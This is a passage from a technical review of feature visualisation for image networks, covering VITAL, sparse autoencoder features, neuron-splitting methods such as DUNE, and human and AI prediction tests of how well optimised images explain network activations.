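| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |

DeepInversion is an older method for class images that also uses the statistics of real activations. CLIP was not used to make any of these images, so the measure based on it is the most informative of the three. On this measure, *VITAL* comes close to real photographs. FID is less useful here because it measures similarity to real activations, which *VITAL* optimises for.

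MACO's low scores are surprising, since it maximises the class logit. Fel and colleagues had reported that VGG16 recognised 90% of the MACO images they made with a different ResNet. The scores may be low because MACO optimises enlarged crops, while this test classifies the whole image. The size of *VITAL*'s lead may therefore depend on the settings.

*VITAL* compared optimised images for 90 inner neurons with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. The AUC score is the chance that an optimised image activates the neuron more strongly than a randomly chosen one of those photographs. It was 0.56 for *VITAL*'s method, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO both maximise the activation, yet their images usually activated the neurons less than these photographs did. Either their searches stopped too early or their constraints were too strict, so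 they are a weak comparison.

In the first user study, 58 participants rated how well an image fitted a class name, rated how well an image for an inner neuron matched photographs that activate it, and described a class image in their own words. *VITAL* did best in all three tasks. The second task favours a method that builds its images from photographs that activate the neuron. The third is the fairest because participants had no hint of the answer. The median similarity between their descriptions and the true class was more than 0.2 higher for *VITAL* than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

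In a second study, 42 participants chose between options. For inner neurons, they were right 95.2% of the time with *VITAL*, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case *VITAL* would have had eight more correct answers than MACO. For classes, participants were right 100% of the time with both *VITAL* and DeepInversion.

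A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. An image for an inner neuron takes two to three minutes.

#### Failures and dependence on the references

Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the loss does little to keep the parts of an object in the right arrangement. *VITAL* had difficulty with complex scenes such as "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner", and its Persian cat had an unrealistic structure. For one vision transformer, the images for "scorpion" and "water snake" didn't clearly show the animal. Participants were less confident about inner neurons than about classes.

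A test with contaminated references shows how much the generated images depend on the reference photographs. Adding 20 images from outside the class reduced the share of results that CLIP recognised from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the results to the intended class, so the network's own classification didn't reveal the problem. References chosen without regard to the target produced incoherent images. *VITAL* therefore summarises dataset examples more than it searches for what would activate the target most, and it can't reveal a kind of input missing from the references.

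### What the methods need

| Method | Images needed | What the researcher must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average starts | About 1,000 photographs of the class or with high activations | The number of groups |
| Centre bias | None | The smoothing schedule |
| Diversity term | None | The number of images, the layer to compare and the weight of the term |
| Faceted objective | A collection for each theme, and ordinary photographs | The themes |
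| *VITAL* | 50 references per image, selected from a larger collection | The layers to match, and the number of groups if there are several facets |

The researcher chooses how many groups k-means returns, and that choice affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues set the number by hand and consider finding the true number an open problem. They also note that the largest group may be large only because it is a mixture that k-means failed to separate.

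These methods can be useful for polysemantic neurons. *VITAL* took the 1,000 patches that most activated a ResNet50 channel, grouped them with k-means and made an image for each group. Channel 909 gave a mattress and a race car, channel 485 a burrito and a dog's body, and channel 1524 a submarine, a bottle of lotion and a bulbul (a songbird). For each of these channels, MACO had produced one confusing image.

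Even when the separate images are clear, their subjects may be related. Goh and colleagues classified 18% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons as polysemantic with interpretable facets, but noticed that the meanings of such neurons often had a suspicious link, though they haven't ruled out coincidence. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Images of the city and the country would look unrelated, but images made with text as the theme might reveal the shared letters.

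Separating the images leaves the network's weights unchanged, and the neuron still passes on a single number. If a mattress and a race car both give channel 909 an activation of 6, the next layer receives 6 in both cases and multiplies it by the same weights. Its output can differ between the two only because of the activations of other channels, which none of these images show.

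## Replacing single neurons with directions and sparse features

The next layer combines the activations of many neurons, and a researcher can likewise maximise a weighted combination of neurons, though choosing the weights is hard.

### The direction objective

Let $a(x)$ be the list of a layer's activations for image $x$. In a convolutional layer, the list may hold the value of every channel at one position, or each channel's mean over all positions. A direction $v$ is a list of weights, one for each entry, and the usual objective is the dot product:

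$$v \cdot a(x) = \sum_i v_i\, a_i(x)$$

With $v = (0, 1, 0, \ldots)$ this is the activation of the second neuron, so single neurons are a special case. The gradient is again a weighted sum of the neurons' own gradients, so the search lowers the activation of any neuron with a negative weight. The length of $v$ affects only the step size and the balance with any penalty, so it is convenient to set it to 1.

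The dot product ignores activity at right angles to $v$, so the image can fill up with unrelated content at no cost. The cosine similarity counts such content against the image:

$$\cos(v, a) = \frac{v \cdot a}{\|v\|\,\|a\|}$$

Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and an image gives activations of (3, 4). The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. Lowering the second activation to 2 leaves the dot product at 3 but raises the cosine to 0.83. However, the cosine doesn't depend on how strong the activations are overall, so an image with activations of (0.03, 0) has the maximum cosine of 1.

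A compromise is to maximise $(v \cdot a)\cos(v, a)^p$, where a larger $p$ puts more weight on purity. With $p = 1$, the three images score 1.8, 2.5 and 0.03. The program should replace a negative cosine with a small positive number, because otherwise two negative factors could multiply to give a high score.

### Three features in two neurons

Consider a layer with two neurons that stores three features in superposition, as overlapping directions. Feature one produces the activations (1, 0), feature two (0.5, 0.87) and feature three (−0.5, 0.87). Each target gives the three features these scores:

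| Target | Feature one | Feature two | Feature three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Direction of feature two | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second neuron responds equally to features two and three, so maximising it favours neither in the image. Feature two scores 1 along its own direction, and the other features score 0.5 each.

Because of those scores of 0.5, even the image for the right direction can contain traces of other features. If the squared strengths of the features can sum to at most 1, as in the cat and car example, the best strengths are proportional to the scores in the table. The image for the second neuron then contains features two and three at strengths of 0.71 each, and the image for the direction contains feature two at 0.82 and the others at 0.41 each.

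Another ambiguity remains even with a better direction. Features one and three together produce (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is the activation vector of feature two. Any objective computed from this layer alone therefore gives the same score to an image showing features one and three as to an image showing feature two. With the dot product, the regulariser can break the tie because it penalises two features at full strength more than one. The cosine is worse in this respect because even faint, equal amounts of features one and three score a perfect 1.

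Even if features one and three rarely occur together in photographs, optimisation can still combine them.

### Joint targets and interpolation

The simplest combination adds two neurons. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. A sum can also single out a feature that neither neuron identifies alone. In the three-feature example, the sum is highest for feature two, at 1.37, compared with 1 for feature one and 0.37 for feature three. The first neuron alone responds most strongly to feature one, and the second responds equally to features two and three.

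A high sum doesn't guarantee that both neurons are active, since 10 + 0 gives the same total as 5 + 5. Checking the two activations separately shows whether both are active.

Interpolation replaces the plain sum with

$$(1 - t)\,a_1(x) + t\,a_2(x)$$

and optimises one image for each of several values of $t$ between 0 and 1. In the example, feature one has the highest score until $t$ reaches about 0.37, when feature two overtakes it. At $t = 1$, features two and three are level. A gradual change in the objective can therefore bring in a different subject partway through the series.

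When a series of images interpolates between two neurons, independent runs tend to place objects differently, which makes the images hard to compare. Olah and colleagues added a small term that rewards similar activations in a lower layer, and built the images from a mixture of shared and separate parameters. These techniques make the transitions look better, so a smooth series is weak evidence that the network represents a continuum between the two neurons. Interpolation also covers only a few directions at a time, while hundreds interact in a real image. In 2017 Olah and colleagues said they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

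### Are single neurons special?

If neurons were no more meaningful than random directions, there would be little reason to visualise them first. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, cites two conflicting results. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They hand-picked the random directions in their figure for interpretability, so the figure doesn't show how common such directions are.

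The three-feature example suggests how a random direction can look meaningful. The features lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Half of all directions, those between −30 and 150 degrees, are within 30 degrees of a feature and give it a score of at least 0.87. Many of them would produce an image that shows mainly one feature. The first neuron points along a feature, but the second lies midway between two, where the image is most mixed. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, a random direction usually overlaps only weakly with any given feature, so the example doesn't indicate how often this happens, but it does show that an interpretable image is weak evidence that the network uses that direction.

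The answer may also differ between networks. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites an argument by Elhage and others that the architecture determines whether neurons have a special role. For example, a layer without a function such as ReLU or GELU lacks the pressure mentioned earlier towards clear single neurons.

### Concept vectors from labelled images

When a researcher already has a concept in mind, labelled images can supply the direction. The method takes four steps:

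1. Collect images that contain the concept, such as horses, and images that don't.
2. Record the layer's activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear probe to separate them, so that $v \cdot a + b$ is positive for horses and negative for the rest.
4. Use the weights $v$, known as a concept activation vector, as the target direction.

A simpler version subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. If two neurons have average activations of (5, 2) for images with horses and (1, 2) for images without them, the direction is (4, 0).

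The probe may learn something that merely accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this on a late layer of ResNet50 with 148 object concepts. For each concept, they trained a probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The layer has far more than 100 activations, and every probe separated its training set perfectly, so training accuracy could not show whether a probe had learned the concept itself.

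They then trained another probe to separate the horse probe's false positives from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. Averaged over all concepts, probes trained this way still detected the actual concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of the two kinds of probe was 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often occur in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

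The accuracy result is strong evidence that a probe can succeed without having found its concept. The similarity of 0.62 is harder to interpret, because the original probe selected the false positives, so they partly reflect its direction. Some false positives may also share real features with the concept, as cows do with horses.

An optimised image can help check whether a vector represents the intended concept. If a "horse" vector produces fences and grass, it has probably learned the setting. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that researchers rarely visualise vectors trained from labels, because they tend to assume that these vectors represent the intended concept. They compared visualisations of several kinds of probe and found that each kind had its own tendencies. Probes that treat all positions alike, or that learn where the object is in the image, generally matched the intended concept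 better.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It rewrites the activations $a$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

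$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

TopK sparse autoencoders have no sparsity penalty and keep only the $K$ most active features for each input. Transcoders are similar, but learn to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

To visualise feature $i$, the program adds the encoder to the network as an extra layer and maximises $f_i$. This is a direction objective followed by a threshold. In the three-feature example, an encoder for feature two might take the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and subtract 0.5. Feature one or three alone would then give 0, and feature two would give 0.5.

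The threshold removes false alarms on photographs, but subtracting a constant doesn't change which image gives the highest activation. At a single position, the best image still contains the three features at strengths of 0.41, 0.82 and 0.41. Features one and three together still give 0.5. An SAE can therefore improve the image only if its direction is better than a neuron's.

#### Golf balls in ResNet-18

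Flovik's golf-ball image came from an SAE trained on the 512 averaged activations that feed the classifier's final layer. The network distinguished only ten classes, one of them "golf ball", and a single feature dominated each class. An image optimised for the class logit might have looked much the same. The example shows that the method works on sparse features, but it is weak evidence that they are clearer than neurons.

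#### Neurons and sparse features compared

Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison in DINOv3. They began with one neuron whose four most activating photographs had little in common. MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS each produced very different images for it, often little more than textures. Next, they used EnergyDPS to make four images for each of 100 random neurons and 100 transcoder features. GPT-5.4 scored how clearly each set showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4:

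| Target | Average score | Sets scoring above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Transcoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

With 100 targets of each kind, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 46 percentage points. But the only rater was an AI model, and the selection of targets may have favoured the features. The average of 2.90 is identical to GPT-5.4's score in the main rater study, which used features that Zhou and colleagues describe at one point as "high-activation". If these were the same features, and the neurons were chosen without regard to activation, that difference could explain part of the gap. The neurons' low scores are consistent with superposition but don't prove it, since a neuron with one broad meaning could produce equally varied images.

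#### Six targets at once

Sparse features don't help every network equally. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used a joint target. For each photograph, they found the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class and maximised the sum of their activations with MACO. They then did the same with six SAE features. The table shows how often the classifier assigned the optimised image to the class it had predicted for the photograph, over 1,000 photographs:

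| Classifier | Six neurons | Six sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The sparse features improved the results for both transformers but worsened them for all three convolutional networks. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers mixing their features more than convolutional networks do.

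The signs of the activations may offer a simpler explanation. With a linear final layer and a baseline of zero, a neuron's contribution is its activation times its weight to the class. A neuron with an activation of −2 and a weight of −1 contributes +2, so it can be among the top six. But the objective raises its activation, which would lower the class score. This can't happen in the ResNets, where a ReLU has removed negative activations, but it can in the transformers. The TopK step mostly keeps positive features, so it would also avoid the problem. The comparison would be fairer if each neuron were weighted by the sign of its class weight. The test also measures only whether the network recognises its own class, so a high score doesn't mean a person would find the image clear.

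#### Features inside a diffusion model

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares raw channels with SAE features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A feature may do different things at different denoising steps, so for each feature Szokalski and Modrzejewski selected up to three steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active, and optimised separate images for each step.

Maximising raw channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The channel's activation reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, so the search did activate it. But the dataset examples were all animals, so the channel may have one broad meaning with several facets. Maximising channel 1214 produced butterfly-like shapes at one step and noise at the others.

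SAE feature 9984 produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every selected step. Its dataset examples shared a diagonal composition but no common object, and the composition would have been hard to spot without the optimised images. The diagonals probably did not come from the starting images, because amplifying the feature in the diffusion model gave grey-beige images with no consistent diagonal structure. Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three steps, and other features produced roses, cables and waterfall foam.

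These examples are convincing individually, but they can't establish a success rate. The evaluation was purely visual, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the regularisers separately for channels and SAE features, mainly on a few of the first 30 of each. Three of the four main examples have much higher index numbers, and it is unclear how they were chosen.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

An SAE replaces the whole layer with a new set of features. PURE and DUNE instead divide one neuron according to which neurons in the previous layer activated it. PURE collects the images that activate a neuron most and uses k-means to group them by these causes, leaving the network unchanged. Bağcı and colleagues call the resulting parts "virtual" and point out that feature visualisation can't be applied to them directly, because they are groups of images with no activation of their own to maximise.

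DUNE turns each group into a unit that can be a target:

1. For the positions or patches where the neuron's activation is highest, it computes the lists of contributions from the previous layer described earlier.
2. It groups these lists with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense clusters and chooses their number itself.
3. If one group relies on an input much more than the others do, that group's part receives the whole weight. If several groups clearly lead, their parts share it, and if none does, all parts share it equally.

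Imagine a neuron that adds inputs for whiskers, car windows and shine, each with a weight of 1. Whiskers matter only for detecting cats, windows only for detecting cars, and shine equally for both. The neuron can therefore be split into a cat part with weights (1, 0, 0.5) and a car part with weights (0, 1, 0.5). For a cat photograph with inputs (3, 0, 1), the parts give 3.5 and 0.5. Their sum is 4, the neuron's original activation, so replacing the neuron with this sum doesn't change the network's output.

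Each part is a direction in the previous layer, and an image optimised for the cat part would gain nothing from car windows. Bağcı and colleagues illustrate the parts with real images, so their evidence concerns whether the targets are coherent rather than how optimised images look. Besides the two scores reported earlier, they asked three vision-language models to compare grids of nine activating images from different methods and choose the more coherent grid. The results for DINOv2 include several kinds of sparse dictionary:

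| Units | Similarity of top images | Comparisons won | Variation in activations preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 43% | 100% |
| Standard SAE | 19.3 | 35% | 48% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 27% | 99.97% |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 34% | 82% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 47% | 89% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 57% | 90% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 78% | 57% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 67% | 100% |

DUNE had the highest similarity, but that measure uses the model's own representation of the images, which is closely related to the contributions that DUNE groups. The AI judges preferred Semi-NMF, which builds the activations from non-negative amounts of a set of directions. But Semi-NMF preserved much less of the layer, and classification accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.3%.

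DUNE works only on linear layers and convolutions with 1-by-1 filters. Parts of different neurons may represent the same concept. If the neurons in the previous layer are polysemantic, a part built from them can still mix concepts.

### Where sparse features still give mixed or empty images

The same table shows that sparse features aren't automatically clearer than neurons. The standard SAE, the JumpReLU SAE and the transcoder all scored below the original neurons on image similarity and with the judges. Zhou and colleagues got good results from a transcoder, but the models, layers and training differed, so the findings don't conflict. Researchers should therefore test a particular dictionary before relying on its features.

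Some features respond to several kinds of object. Flovik found one that responded to churches and to petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches. The feature may represent a single shape, in which case an image mixing the two objects would be misleading. Flovik also found that classes shared more features with CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

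A clean image can also leave out part of what a feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature at increasing activations. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball. At the highest activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. An image made only by maximising the feature would therefore suggest that it responds to tennis balls, without showing that it also responds to the court.

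Other searches produced almost nothing. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the human-figure feature gave plain images at its third step, with an activation of 1.8 compared with 6.7 at its best. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also started from random noise for six SAE features and six raw channels, and all twelve searches ended in noise. Feature 14 at first gave a muddy, crowd-like texture, and showed cables only after they strengthened the random transformations. An empty or muddled image may therefore result from the starting point, the denoising step or the regulariser, even when the feature has a clear meaning.

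A dictionary can also miss content. The TopK SAE in the table left about 11% of the variation in DINOv2's activations unexplained, and using its reconstruction in their place lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 82.2%. No image made for one of its features would show what the unexplained 11% contains. Retraining the dictionary may also change the features. When Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data, the average similarity between matched directions was about 87% for Archetypal SAE, which is designed for stability, and about 92% for DUNE. The other SAEs were less consistent than DUNE, so an image for one of their features may have no close counterpart after retraining.

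## Checking what the image says about the network

A successful run shows only that one image strongly activates the target, whether that target is a neuron, a direction or a sparse feature. Anyone can confirm this by running the image through the network. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that a channel whose image shows fur also responds to fur in photographs. That claim needs a separate test, because the channel may be responding to something in the image that never occurs in a photograph.

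Suppose the optimised image shows fur and gives an activation of 30. If photographs of fur average 8 and all others average 1, the channel does respond selectively to fur. If photographs of carpets and grass average 7, it responds to a wider range of textures. If photographs of fur average only 1, the image was misleading. A prediction test can distinguish these cases, but ratings of how clear the image looks can't. In the test, people study the image and then predict which of two new photographs activates the channel more, and their answers are checked against the measured activations.

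### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such test on a network's inner layers. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it least. The references were either photographs or optimised images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

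The 10 participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs than with optimised images.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references:

| References | Optimised images | Photographs |
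|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

The second row repeats the conditions of the first experiment, but the score for optimised images is 10 points lower. With so few participants, the exact benefit of optimised images is uncertain. Photographs did better in both experiments, so their advantage is more certain. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

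Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how the network treats real inputs. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict activations, but a participant could match two dog photographs by their lawns and answer correctly without knowing what activated the channel.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

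Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test in which matching scenery, such as lawns, would not help participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different area. One square lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. If optimised images isolate causes, as their defenders claim, they should be especially useful for this task.

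The experiment involved 323 online participants, and the two lead researchers also took the test. Each of five conditions had 50 online participants, with chance again at 50%:

| References | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs with all but one patch blurred, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66–67% |

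Optimised images helped, but no more than photographs did. Even the lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Two simple rules that don't use the reference images, keeping the main object visible or covering the area with the least contrast, reached 63%.

The square was 90 pixels wide and covered about a sixth of GoogLeNet's input. It could hide a dog's whole face, so someone who had learned that the channel responds only to the eye would have no advantage in the test. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape limit the test's precision. Their result is good evidence against a large causal advantage for optimised images, but a finer edit might still reveal a small one.

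### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, for which Olah and colleagues had developed their settings. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task for 767 units in nine networks, including some that were larger and some trained on far more images. More than 1,900 people took part, and 30 people judged each unit.

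With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all the networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. They worked clearly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, though photographs were still far more helpful. The improvement fits the earlier observation that such training reduces high-frequency noise.

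The method used to make the images may explain part of the deficit. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term for each network, but otherwise used the method developed for GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues reported in the same year that this method fails on modern architectures. For vision transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues rejected the method of Ghiasi and colleagues because they found one of its steps hard to justify. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how good the best possible images for a transformer would be.

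Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a harder version of the task on two networks, replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of activation. These activations are still unusually strong, as only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would activate the unit more. Accuracy nevertheless fell almost to chance when the references were optimised images, and dropped sharply when they were photographs. The activations formed a single smooth distribution, so there was no sign that accuracy fell because the less extreme photographs belonged to a separate group with a different meaning. People who can recognise the inputs that activate a unit most may therefore understand little about its ordinary behaviour.

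### Predicting sparse features

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) applied the prediction test to sparse autoencoder features, using the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra instead of human participants. For each of 1,000 features, they selected five pairs of photographs. The two photographs in each pair had similar overall representations in DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, another general-purpose image model, but activated the feature to very different degrees. GPT-5.6-Terra had to choose the photograph with the higher activation, so chance was again 50%.

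Gu and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence, including photographs with high and low activations and edited images. To make the edited images, they changed the feature's strength in the model's representation of a photograph and used a decoder to turn the result back into an image. For one feature, the most activating photographs suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature in the edited images made the tail whiter, which suggested that it responded to colour.

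These are some of the accuracies for DINOv3:

| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Photographs with high activations | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Photographs with high and low activations | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same photographs plus edited images | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Across both models and all four datasets, adding photographs with low activations raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Adding the edited images as well changed it by −0.7 to +1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the smallest of these changes may be due to chance.

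Low-activation photographs helped a lot, which agrees with Borowski and colleagues' finding that participants did better when they saw both extremes. The edited images start from a real photograph, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of images optimised from noise. An AI judge may also detect different things from a person. The design is still useful for feature visualisation because it makes large tests affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000.

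### Comparing the paths of optimised images and photographs

An optimised image for "cat" and a photograph of a cat may both activate the cat output while activating quite different neurons in earlier layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using GoogLeNet's output units because the class each one represents is known.

For each layer, they compared three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with an optimised image of its class. They measured how similarly the two images in each pair activated the layer, using a rank correlation. If the three average similarities are $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{diff}}$ and $s_{\text{opt}}$, the rescaled score is

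$$\frac{s_{\text{opt}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the network processes the optimised image as it would another photograph of the same class. A score of 0 means that the image is no closer to photographs of that class than a photograph of some other class is. For example, the score would be 0.1 if the similarity to photographs of the class were 0.50 for another photograph of that class, 0.30 for a photograph of a different class and 0.32 for the optimised image.

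The scores stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

Low scores in the earliest layers are expected, because optimised images have unusual colours and textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences, but argue that the similarity should at least appear in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. Its absence there is a serious problem for the standard recipe. Still, a score below 1 can have a harmless cause. Photographs of aeroplanes share blue skies as well as wings, so an optimised image with only wings would score lower even if wings alone are enough to activate the unit.

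The check covers one method on one network, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for every new method. Passing it doesn't prove that an image is trustworthy. A high score would be even less informative for a method like *VITAL*, which directly matches the activations of real photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

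### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Their theoretical argument begins with an ideal case. Suppose the optimisation finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and the researcher wants to predict the activation $f(x)$ of any other image $x$. One can always guess the midpoint, $(f_{\max} + f_{\min})/2$, and be wrong by at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

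Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees anything better. Knowing that training minimised the network's error doesn't help. The two images don't even guarantee a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A one-pixel image shows why. Let the pixel $x$ run from 0 to 1, and compare these two units:

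$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$$

Suppose two units each have an activation of 0 when their input $x$ is 0 and an activation of 1 when $x = 1$. Their visualisations could be identical, even if at $x = 0.8$ the first gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.

With more than one pixel, even different linear functions can have the same maximum and minimum points. If two pixels each range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), $(3x_1 + 4x_2)/7$ and $(6x_1 + x_2)/7$ are both highest when both pixels are white and lowest when both are black. With only the first pixel white, they give 0.43 and 0.86. A limit on the image's overall intensity would solve this problem for linear neurons, but not for deep networks.

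Researchers can make predictions if they know more about the function. For example, if an activation can change only slowly as the image changes, they can use the extremes to tell which one $f(x)$ is closer to. Geirhos and colleagues therefore suggest building networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but useful predictions about particular networks are still possible. It concerns the worst function that fits the two images, and trained networks may behave much better. The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment shows that optimised images can carry information about photographs. The theorem also assumes that the researcher has only the two images. Photographs with moderate activations supply the information missing from these extremes.

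### Super-stimuli

Bladon and Bent's super-stimulus for the face area outdid a line drawing as well as the portrait photograph. TRIBE v2, the brain model they used, gave these values, where zero is the average response:

| Input | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image may get four times the photograph's response by exaggerating eyes and noses, or by exploiting patterns that people would never associate with faces, so the stronger response doesn't make it four times as face-like. Bladon and Bent found signs of both. Their colour image showed a face beneath a fine, tinted texture and reached a response of 0.343. A greyscale image without that texture reached 0.339, so the texture wasn't necessary for the strong response, though the greyscale image could still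 contain less obvious patterns of the same kind.

The face is easy to recognise because neuroscientists already know what the region does. The parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, is a better test of what the method would reveal about an unfamiliar target. All five runs for it produced parallel straight lines. Bladon and Bent decline to interpret these as scenes, and someone who didn't know the region's role would be unlikely to guess it from the lines.

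A strong response also doesn't show that an image is specific to its target. The image optimised for V3, an early visual area, produced a predicted response of 0.179 there but 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4, even though the objective penalised the average response in the rest of the cortex. The activations of other targets are therefore worth recording too.

Bladon and Bent did not measure anyone's brain, so their results show what drives TRIBE v2, which may differ from what drives the face area itself.

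### Tuning the method until the images look meaningful

An essay on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, which shares the title *Feature Visualization* with the Distill article, describes two levels of optimisation. The program adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and researchers adjust the regularisers and other settings, keeping the changes that make the images easier to understand. The images are therefore readable partly because researchers selected for readability, so they are weak evidence that the network itself works in a way people can understand.

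The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries several statistical analyses and reports the one that worked. Trying several is fine as long as the researcher treats the result as exploratory and tests it separately. Suppose a unit has nothing to do with faces, but each choice of settings has a 10% chance of producing a face-like image. If a researcher tries ten independent settings, the chance of getting at least one such image is about 65%.

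Researchers suppress high-frequency patterns in feature visualisations because people can't interpret them, but nobody has conclusively shown that networks don't use such patterns in photographs. Removing them could hide part of what the target responds to.

Researchers can also select images after the optimisation. Bladon and Bent optimised images for the face area from five random seeds, but replaced one of the five in their main display with the clearest face their method had ever produced. They disclose this, and also recommend choosing representative images by eye, because the run with the highest activation may not give the clearest picture. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the display weaker evidence than five unselected images would be.

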